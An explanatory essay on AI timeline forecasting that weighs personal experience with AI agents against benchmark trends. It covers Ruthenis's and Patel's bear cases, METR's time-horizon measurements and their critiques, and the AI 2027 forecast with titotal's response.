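# Should hands-on experience with AI agents count more than benchmark trends in judging AI timelines?

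## The dispute and the evidence from personal use

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a probability for each year. People ask most often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, although writers define it differently. In 2024 and 2025, people argued about timelines on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety, and on the blogs around it. They had the same models to look at but disagreed about which facts about those models should change a forecast.

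Some writers tried AI agents, which are language models that take many steps on their own towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. They found the agents brittle and lengthened their timelines. Others relied instead on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, on which each new model tended to beat the last. They most often cited a curve from the research organisation METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled human. Participants used the word "vibes" for impressions formed by using a model without measuring anything.

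### What an experience can show

People use "hands-on experience" to mean at least three things. The most concrete is seeing an agent fail at a task. This shows that a particular model, with a particular prompt and harness (the software that gives a model its tools and memory), failed on that occasion. A more skilled user might have got it to work, so a failure proves less than a success does.

People who feel that AI saves them time are guessing how long the same work would have taken without it. Giving each new model the same real work is more informative. This amounts to a private benchmark with one judge, and the work is unlikely to be in any model's training data.

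Personal experience with agents should change a forecast only to the extent that the experience is more likely under one timeline than under another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance, then spends a month with agents and finds them brittle. Suppose also that agents are 80% likely to be brittle at this point if AGI is coming by 2030, and 95% likely if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the new forecast is (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 46%, which is roughly four percentage points lower than before.

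Ten friends with the same complaint add less evidence than it seems, because they are mostly describing the same two or three models. If their reports were independent, the forecast would fall to about 15%. Brittleness should lower the forecast a lot only if it would be surprising when AGI is close. For instance, if the chance of seeing brittleness is 30% when AGI is close and 90% when it isn't, the forecast drops from 50% to 25%. Much of the dispute is about how far apart those two chances are, though the participants seldom put it in those terms.

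### Ruthenis's bear case

On 4 March 2025, Thane Ruthenis, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, asked the LessWrong forum how much language models were really boosting programmers' productivity. The next day he posted *A Bear Case* there, in which he claimed that no known way of improving these models would lead to AGI.

Ruthenis starts from the observation that a model will manage one task and fail a nearly identical one, even when any human who could do the first could do the second. He infers that a model can solve only problems whose solutions were in its training data and problems very similar to those. He thinks models look more general than this because nobody has a good grasp of what the training data contains.

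Ruthenis argues that readers supply some of the intelligence they perceive in a model's output. He calls this eisegesis, which means reading one's own ideas into a text. In a brainstorm, the human picks the promising suggestion out of several and steers the next step, and the conversation's progress depends on those few choices. Ruthenis had been fooled himself by Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing literature surveys. Its first reports struck him as dense and insightful, but after he got used to its phrasing they read like any other machine text.

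He expects models' lasting weakness to be agency. Long tasks require a model to stay on target after the problem has grown far more complicated than anything it memorised, and he saw coding agents break down in complex codebases and game-playing agents get stuck in loops. He thinks more training gives models a bigger stock of templates, which "lets them fool people for longer".

He thought METR's benchmark tasks took place in unrealistically clean environments, where the easiest approach was the correct one. This objection is fair, but the way he reached it should count slightly against it. Before looking, he had at least four possible faults in mind (leaked answers, a bias towards simple problems, prompts that gave too much away, and clean environments), so he was likely to find something.

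The conclusion is less bearish than the title. He expects language models to become useful tools and AGI to arrive by some other approach, in 5 to 15 years "at a rough guess". When a reader asked how he got that date, he said he based it on how many new ideas seemed to be missing and how big they were. So his experience with models supports his claim about the route to AGI, but provides very little support for the date.

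Ruthenis distrusts other people's impressions of language models. He suggested that users adored one version of Claude, Anthropic's model, mostly for its personality, and that people who "desperately" want language models to be a big deal are fooling themselves. A commenter replied that more people desperately want them to be a small deal. Ruthenis agreed that the suspicion applies to both groups, and said his "tiebreaker" was direct experience working with the models, including attempts to replicate the most impressive claims about them.

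That experience was not systematic, and he told another reader that he does not really run experiments. He feeds models research papers, asks them about mathematics and physics, and talks through whatever theoretical problem he is working on. This tests them on work he understands well, which is an advantage over a benchmark. But he is the only judge, and his conclusion that the model is remixing templates "in a fundamentally sleepwalk-y manner" is an impression.

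### What the commenters made of it

LessWrong's moderators curated *A Bear Case*, which means they recommended it to all the forum's readers, and one of them called it among the best bear cases they had read. Several commenters put their agreement with its rough picture at 60%, about 70%, and 60 to 70%. The highest figure in the thread was about 80%, which matches the confidence Ruthenis stated.

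One commenter accepted almost everything he said about language models but still expected human-level AGI "soonish". The commenter saw a model as like a genius with amnesia who can't stay on task, and thought engineers could add the missing memory and self-management by fairly obvious means. Someone who thinks this expects agents to be brittle until those additions work, so for them brittleness is almost no evidence about timing.

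Ruthenis argued that hands-on experience should count for more because the crude agent programs of early 2023 would have brought out any trace of autonomy in these models. A commenter answered that failing to draw out an ability is poor evidence that it is absent. Long step-by-step reasoning had looked hopeless with prompting alone, the commenter noted, but it appeared once companies applied reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good result. About a thousand worked examples were then enough to transfer it to another model. The same training might also bring out agency. Ruthenis replied that reasoning had at least shown early signs of working, while agency had not, and that he had included this possibility in the 20% chance he gave to being wrong.

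The longest exchange was about whether agency was improving at all. A commenter who put their 50% mark in 2028 thought that models had probably been getting better at long-horizon work and would continue to, as companies trained them in more varied environments. Ruthenis thought that models had made little progress, and that training would only let them work up to a fixed horizon, with each extension requiring steeply more computation.

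He then asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, for an opinion. Kokotajlo said that training on theorems that take months to prove would force a model to learn which intermediate results are worth pursuing. Ruthenis objected that reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to strengthen, and a model that never proves such a theorem has none. Kokotajlo replied that companies would lengthen the problems gradually, perhaps doubling their length every six months. Ruthenis predicted that this would "somehow not work."

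Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, disputed another of Ruthenis's claims, that big advances come as jumps from disfavoured lines of research. Ruthenis had argued that nobody reached the aeroplane by improving carriages, and his example from AI was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Kwa answered that the transformer rested on several earlier inventions, and that a graph of how well models predict text shows basically no break when it arrived. He gave even odds that another big architectural innovation would change only the slope of progress. Elsewhere in the exchange, a commenter pointed to a public contest to train a small language model quickly, in which 21 separate innovations had cut the training time fifteenfold.

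Ruthenis replied that cars also came from tinkering, but not from tinkering with horses. This is a good point about where ideas come from, but it gives less support to his forecast. If many small improvements can add up to the missing ability, a user who finds today's agent hopeless has learned little about how many improvements remain.

Another researcher in the thread had tested every few months whether language models could help with their own mathematical work, and reported a flat "no" from 2022 to 2024. Claude 3.7 could answer questions about their notes accurately enough to shorten the time they needed to get back into a project, which was usually a day to a week. Claude 4 could carry a half-finished argument a step or two further before going wrong. OpenAI's o3-pro sometimes found exactly the right idea and sometimes produced a polished proof that assumed its own conclusion. The researcher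 concluded that someone who keeps returning to the same demanding work is much harder to fool with a pleasant personality. Ruthenis did not dispute the improvement, but said it was the kind he would have expected and that he would worry when models started producing and modifying new ideas on their own.

### How his predictions fared

In March 2025 Ruthenis expected the probability of rival views to "evaporate by this year's end". In September he commented under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025) that he had spent months trying o3 on mathematical research and Claude Opus 4.1 on code. Both fell below his expectations, specifically in agency, and he was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. He granted that his own lack of prompting skill explained some of this. Yet he still gave about 20% to scenarios in which language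 models become transformative or catastrophic, the same figure he had given in March for the chance that he was wrong.

He had also predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had on GPT-4. In August 2025, many users considered GPT-5 a flop, roughly as he had led readers to expect. Zvi described a botched launch and a modest gain over o3, but also a very large gain over the original GPT-4, in line with earlier progress, so each camp could cite the release as support.

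When pressed, Ruthenis named three things he was 95% sure AI would not do by the end of 2025, then lowered the figure to 76% to allow for his whole picture being wrong. He said AI would not suggest useful, non-obvious directions for his research, play games like *Pokémon* competently without specific training, or stop failing trick questions such as whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The *Pokémon* prediction held through 2025, but *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of her own predictions, records that Claude Opus 4.7 beat *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, an essay with a very similar diagnosis, reports that new models still failed trick questions in the autumn of 2025. It adds that such riddles take a person a minute or two, so a measure based on task length would class them as easy.

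His view has held up less well in programming. He listed several things that would change his mind, including agents that build a massive codebase for a novel problem without human help, and competent programmers all switching to "vibe coding", in which they describe what they want and let the model write it. By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, and outside users were describing whole applications built from one prompt. Neither quite meets his criteria, which require a novel problem and a switch by all competent programmers. But the prediction that training models on gradually longer problems would fail looks wrong, at least for software.

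Ruthenis also wrote in the post that if "math is solved", he could not estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might be void. By July 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the kind of result that makes this exception relevant. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* offers a way to keep the bear case anyway. It suggests that proving a fully stated theorem may need only a huge memory for known tricks, whereas inventing something like information theory needs new concepts, so models could automate formal mathematics without being AGI. The distinction is coherent, but it also protects the bear case from the kind of result that Ruthenis had said in advance could threaten it.

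### Patel and learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, reached longer timelines from more ordinary use. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he reported spending over 100 hours building small language-model tools for his show, to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays. He rated the results "5/10", although these are short tasks with text in and text out, about as favourable to a language model as real work gets.

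Patel was less concerned about the score than about its failure to improve. A new employee may also start at five out of ten, but picks up the employer's taste and learns from small failures. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No set of notes would be good enough for this to work. Models lack the ability to keep learning from experience, known as continual learning, and Patel did not see an easy way to add it to current ones.

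He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, as well as a competent manager. He also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work.

Patel may well have used the tools poorly, and better prompts or a better harness may well have raised his score of five. That would be a serious objection if his case rested on the score, but it doesn't answer his comparison with an employee, who improves without anyone rewriting their instructions. His argument is weaker when he moves from "the models cannot learn my job" to "most of the economic value has to wait until they can". That step depends on how many jobs are like his, which he cannot determine from 100 hours with podcast transcripts.

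In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel called himself moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term. This time he based his argument on what AI companies were doing. They were paying for training environments that taught models particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He reasoned that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. The argument has a gap, because a company might train a model in coding to speed up the research that leads to models that learn better.

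### The reversal of late 2025

While Patel was writing that, many users were changing their minds. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes this in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called AI agents slop and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer."

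Wiblin estimates that, through December, tens of thousands of programmers reported that they could finally leave an agent alone with a substantial project, a change he credits to Claude Opus 4.5. As far as he could tell, there had been no progress on continual learning or any of the other supposed obstacles. He attributes the change to companies training the models with more data and computation, which lowered the chance of a mistake at each step until delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it.

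A hypothetical example shows how abrupt that can feel. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any error ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs, and one that gets 99.9% right finishes 90%. A person who tried both would say agents had gone from useless to good. Personal use reliably reveals that agents have crossed a threshold but is a poor way to predict it, because agents below the threshold all feel about equally broken.

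This counts against the inference Ruthenis and Patel drew from their failures, at least for coding. It does not justify the opposite inference from Karpathy's success, because programming is unusually easy to check and companies had concentrated on it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 performed well above its author's expectations. Its large updates concern software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas, whereas Patel's complaint was about work judged only by whether the boss likes it.

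Forecasts had shifted with the mood. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how, after OpenAI's first reasoning models (o1 and o3), short timelines spread in late 2024 and early 2025, gave way to scepticism during 2025, and returned early in 2026. Wiblin's video on why experts' timelines had lengthened came out just as they were shortening again.

Forecasters who work from trend lines also use their impressions of AI systems. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model counts an AI as able to automate coding once it can complete tasks of a certain length with 80% reliability. When the project updated its timelines in early 2026, Kokotajlo cut that length from 3 years to 1, citing the "impressiveness" of Claude Opus 4.6.

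Benchmark scores over the same months were far steadier than users' opinions. Wiblin cites an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines about 40 benchmarks. It rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times faster from September 2024, with no slowdown in the autumn of 2025, when users were most pessimistic.

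## Benchmark trends and METR's time horizons

Even a steadily rising benchmark score is hard to turn into a forecast, partly because benchmarks saturate. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the score stops rising however much the models improve. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, noted that this happens sooner with each new benchmark. Designers also tend to pick questions because current models fail them, which distorts any comparison with people.

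The units of benchmark scores are also a problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which every degree is the same increase in temperature. A rise from 40% to 50% on a coding test might mean that a model has learned one trick, or that it can now do a junior programmer's job. The score ranks two models but doesn't show how far apart they are, which forecasters need to know. The Epoch AI index that Wiblin cites avoids saturation by pooling many tests, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that pooling makes its units harder to interpret.

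METR's solution was to use a unit that everyone already understands, the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. To measure it, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, each scored by a program. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script. They wrote these to measure models as weak as GPT-2, from 2019. Another 97, mostly from a collection called HCAST, are problems in software, machine learning and security that take between a minute and about 30 hours. For example, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The last seven, from a suite called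 RE-Bench, are open-ended machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

METR then timed people on the tasks, collecting over 800 attempts that totalled 2,529 hours. Most attempts were by contractors with about five years' experience in the relevant field, who earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. A task's length is the geometric mean time of its successful attempts. For the 21 tasks with no usable successful attempt, researchers estimated the length.

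Each of 13 models tried each task about eight times, using a simple harness that let it run commands. Anything below the target score counted as a failure. Success fell fairly smoothly as tasks got longer, provided length was on a logarithmic scale, so METR fitted each model's results with this curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

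Suppose a model has h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6. On a four-hour task, log₂ 60 − log₂ 240 = −2, so its predicted success rate is σ(−1.2), or about 23%. Its 80% horizon is the task length t at which its predicted success rate is 80%. σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x = ln 4, or about 1.39, so log₂(60/t) = 1.39/0.6, or about 2.31, and t = 60/2^2.31, or about 12 minutes. The model's horizon is therefore one hour for a user who can tolerate failure half the time, but about 12 minutes for one who can tolerate it only 20% of the time.

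A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long the agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. So two programmers with jobs of the same length could accurately report opposite experiences with the same model.

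### What the first measurements showed

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at around 50 minutes, and its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. They found that the horizon had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 171 to 249 days). Growth in 2024 looked faster, but they could not easily distinguish the difference from noise.

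The graph became very influential. Transformer's article *Against the METR graph* cites a Google DeepMind engineer who thought many people first encountered the argument that AI would be a big deal through the graph.

The researchers also looked at how agents failed. Of 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, 12 failed because the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. For o1, released about a year later, it was 2 of 32. Getting stuck in a loop was one of the failures that put Ruthenis off agents, and on these tasks it had become rare. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, although the tasks it failed were harder than the ones GPT-4 failed.

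To check whether the trend depended on tidy tasks, METR scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But models improved at much the same pace on messier and cleaner tasks. From January 2023 on, success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups.

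This is the paper's best evidence that the trend isn't an artefact of clean tasks, but the researchers only compared clean tasks with slightly less clean ones. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas the researchers thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

### The curve in 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14. On the new tasks, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since the start of 2024. A month later METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that the Opus 4.6 result had made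 this guess seem much too conservative by early March. She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because METR had almost no tasks left that were hard enough to test Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
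| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. The benchmark had saturated in a little over a year, although it was meant to avoid that problem.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next report, came out on 20 November 2026. It used harder tasks and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new suite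 are estimates, so the work-week figure probably needs a wide margin of error too.

The November report also covered tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of them. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers marked. The researchers rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, but found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

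So models are improving at judgment as well, but we can't calculate a doubling time from a change in verbal grade. This kind of judgment is also closer to the work Patel complained about than the coding tasks are.

### What could be wrong with the level

A forecast depends on the curve's level (how long the horizon is today) and its slope (how fast the horizon doubles). An error in the level shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount, however far ahead that date is. If every measured horizon is five times too long, the true horizon reaches any given length 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5) later than forecast, which is about eight months at the November pace or sixteen at the pace in the 2025 paper. The effect of an error in the slope grows with every year of the forecast.

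Most of the popular criticisms are about the level of METR's time horizons. Ruthenis objected that METR's tasks were unrealistically clean, and METR agrees that they are much cleaner than most paid work. In follow-up research, METR found that agents do substantially worse when they are graded on the whole result and not just on what a program can check.

Time horizons also vary by domain. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR on the measure's limitations (2026), reported that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other domains, starting from different levels. That is a good answer for the domains it measured, but the tasks in those domains still had a definite score.

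Another objection is that METR's human testers were new to the code they worked on. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve some real issues from METR's own software. The agents did about as well as their time horizons predicted when task length was based on contractors' times, but worse than predicted when it was based on maintainers' times. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

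This partly explains why experienced programmers were less impressed than the graph would lead you to expect. If the gap is 5 to 18 times, then at the November pace, agents would seem roughly 8 to 15 months behind the trend line to an expert in a codebase. Their experience is accurate and consistent with the trend.

Critics also say that a 50% success rate is useless in practice. METR accepts that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. In the 2025 paper, though, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212, so requiring more reliability shortened the horizon but barely changed how fast it grew. METR expects the same at higher success rates but can't test it, because measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with fewer than 1% of them faulty.

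Even the level of the 80% horizon is disputed. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR overstates it about tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Alternative curves in a modelling note by METR (2026) instead raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The dispute matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to delegate today, but much less for timelines, since the essay proposing the tenfold correction estimates that it would shift them by no more than about a year.

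The human times are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post from 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how this uncertainty affects the time horizons. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR had guessed in its note that noise was making the best models' horizons about 30% too long, so it isn't clear whether the horizons should be corrected up or down.

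The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. That makes sense, because an error that stretches all task lengths by the same factor also stretches every model's horizon by that factor.

### What could be wrong with the slope

An error changes the measured growth rate only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones, or new models differently from old ones. ErnestScribbler identifies a possible error of this kind that the reanalysis could not test. If METR's stronger testers took on the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured.

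Something like this has already happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 104 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They attributed the difference to annotators underestimating how long the easiest fixes take.

The shortage of long tasks affects both the estimated time horizons and how fast they appear to grow. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have measured human times. If researchers' estimates for the rest are consistently too high or too low, METR could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025, as Kwa acknowledges in a note for METR.

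*How to game the METR plot* makes a related criticism. In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, but METR had only 14 tasks in that range, and their topics were public. An AI company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. METR checked for this by recalculating horizons without the publicly available tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because its high scores on RE-Bench were excluded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon.

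A commenter defended the graph by saying that the evidence for exponential growth doesn't rest on those few tasks, because the trend goes back six years and appears in other datasets. This strongly supports the claim that horizons are growing exponentially, but only weakly supports any particular recent doubling time. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 for mostly the same models, largely because the tasks had changed. Six years of data can't settle whether horizons are now doubling every three months, which would mean sixteenfold growth in a year, or every five months, which would mean about fivefold growth.

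Lewis's complaint about units also applies to time horizons, though less severely, because equal steps on the logarithmic scale are not equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to the relation between how long tasks take humans and how difficult they are for AI, and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that growth is exponential, and the relation is close to a straight line outside that range. But models crossed the flat part in the years after GPT-4, which may have made progress in that period look faster than it was.

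Rising running costs could also affect the slope. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, discusses whether progress comes from spending more to run each model. METR limits the time and text an agent can use, then checks that the limit was high enough, so a horizon measures what a model can do on an adequate budget, not whether it is cheaper than a person. If each doubling also needs a much bigger budget, some of the growth comes from higher spending and could slow when money runs short, unless the price of a given ability falls quickly enough to compensate.

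The most serious doubt about the slope of METR's trend comes from how companies train models. They can use reinforcement learning on any task that a program can score, and METR admits that it is hard to write scoreable tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies already train on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. AI may therefore be improving more slowly on messy work than on METR's tasks, in addition to being worse at it.

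The messiness test in the 2025 paper found no such gap, but it used mainly models from 2023 and 2024, most of which came before companies used this kind of training heavily. METR's new judgment tasks are a better test for it. But there are few of them so far, and Matt Putz, a researcher on the November report, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America.

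## Forecasts built on the trend: AI 2027 and its critics

To get a date from METR's curve, a forecaster has to decide how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can do the job in question (the target horizon). They also have to decide what shape the curve will take until then, and how far AI's performance on real work lags behind its benchmark performance.

### From a curve to a date

If the horizon starts at one hour, roughly where the best models were in March 2025, it has to double about 7.4 times to reach a work month of 167 hours (log₂ 167 ≈ 7.4). That takes 52 months at seven months per doubling, the pace in METR's first paper, or 27 months at 3.6 months per doubling, the pace METR reported in November 2026. Raising the target to a work year of 2,000 hours adds 25 months at the slower pace or 13 at the faster one.

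A forecaster can account for the gap between benchmark tasks and real work by adding doublings to the trend. Redwood Research estimates that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. At the faster doubling pace, that delays the forecast date by only four to six months.

The shape of the curve can matter much more. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take

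T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Models now reach a horizon of one work month after 38 months instead of 52 at the slower starting pace, or 19 instead of 27 at the faster one. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10T months. Any target, however long, is therefore at most 70 months away at the slower starting pace or 36 at the faster one, whatever horizon the models start from.

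### The AI 2027 forecast

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate coding and then become superintelligent during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 was the single year they had thought most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland, a co-author, recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They had mostly finished before METR published its graph, so the date did not come from it.

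Much of the arithmetic in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, did come from the graph. In the supplement, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers.

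Their first method extends METR's trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland put a 45% probability on steady exponential growth, 45% on the accelerating curve described above, and 10% on a slowdown. The simulation then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one month because companies have better models than they release, and speeds up progress as AI starts to help with research.

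Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real projects. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks to allow for the difference between the benchmark and real projects. Jurkovic set the target at six weeks. The targets are more than six doublings apart, yet both forecasters got a median of 2027. With steady growth, AI would reach the higher target 28 months after the lower one, but on the accelerating curve it would take only eight months, even before AI speeds up research.

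The second method starts from the date when models saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, and adds the time needed to close each remaining gap to a superhuman coder. Lifland allowed 18 months for models to reach month-long tasks, 3 for handling large codebases, 6 for working without feedback from a scoring program, and about 15 for everything else. These are months of progress at the 2024 pace, so they take less calendar time once AI speeds up research. He trusted this method more, and its median forecast was December 2028.

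The feedback gap resembles Patel's complaint about work that depends on taste. Jurkovic estimated it at 3 months, while forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated 18. Lifland explained that benchmark progress had repeatedly surprised him and he had seen less effect on real work than he would have expected. So he included his impressions of AI in use in the forecast as a number of months.

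*Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at guessing what a job requires, so new gaps turn up whenever AI crosses the old ones. A reply there says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from AGI, but accepts the warning, since people once thought playing chess well would require general intelligence. Lifland and Jurkovic included a gap for unknown problems, but Lifland estimated it at only 5.5 months.

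After allowing for things outside both methods, Lifland's median was 2030, Jurkovic's 2028 and FutureSearch's 2033.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the forecast's text and code. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) is mostly about the accelerating curve, which titotal thought had very little support.

Lifland and Jurkovic pointed out that doubling times were shorter in 2024 than over the whole period. titotal answered that this could be a one-time shift to a faster but steady pace. They also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far fewer examples and tutorials for long projects than for short ones. A third argument was that companies now release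 models sooner after training them. This counts against a speedup, because if older models were released longer after training, progress between models was slower than their release dates suggest.

In March 2026, Cotra gave a better reason to expect acceleration. She argued that a year-long software project consists mostly of shorter tasks, so agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to make steady progress on projects of any size. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. Still, her argument explains why horizons might grow much faster once they reach a certain length.

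titotal also showed how little the starting point mattered. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. This change adds about 36 doublings. With steady growth at 4.5 months each, they would take over 13 years. On the accelerating curve with Lifland's ten-year target, they delay the date by eight months.

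Lifland responded that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the chance of acceleration. That is reasonable, but the equation doesn't link the two, so the forecaster has to make that adjustment by judgment.

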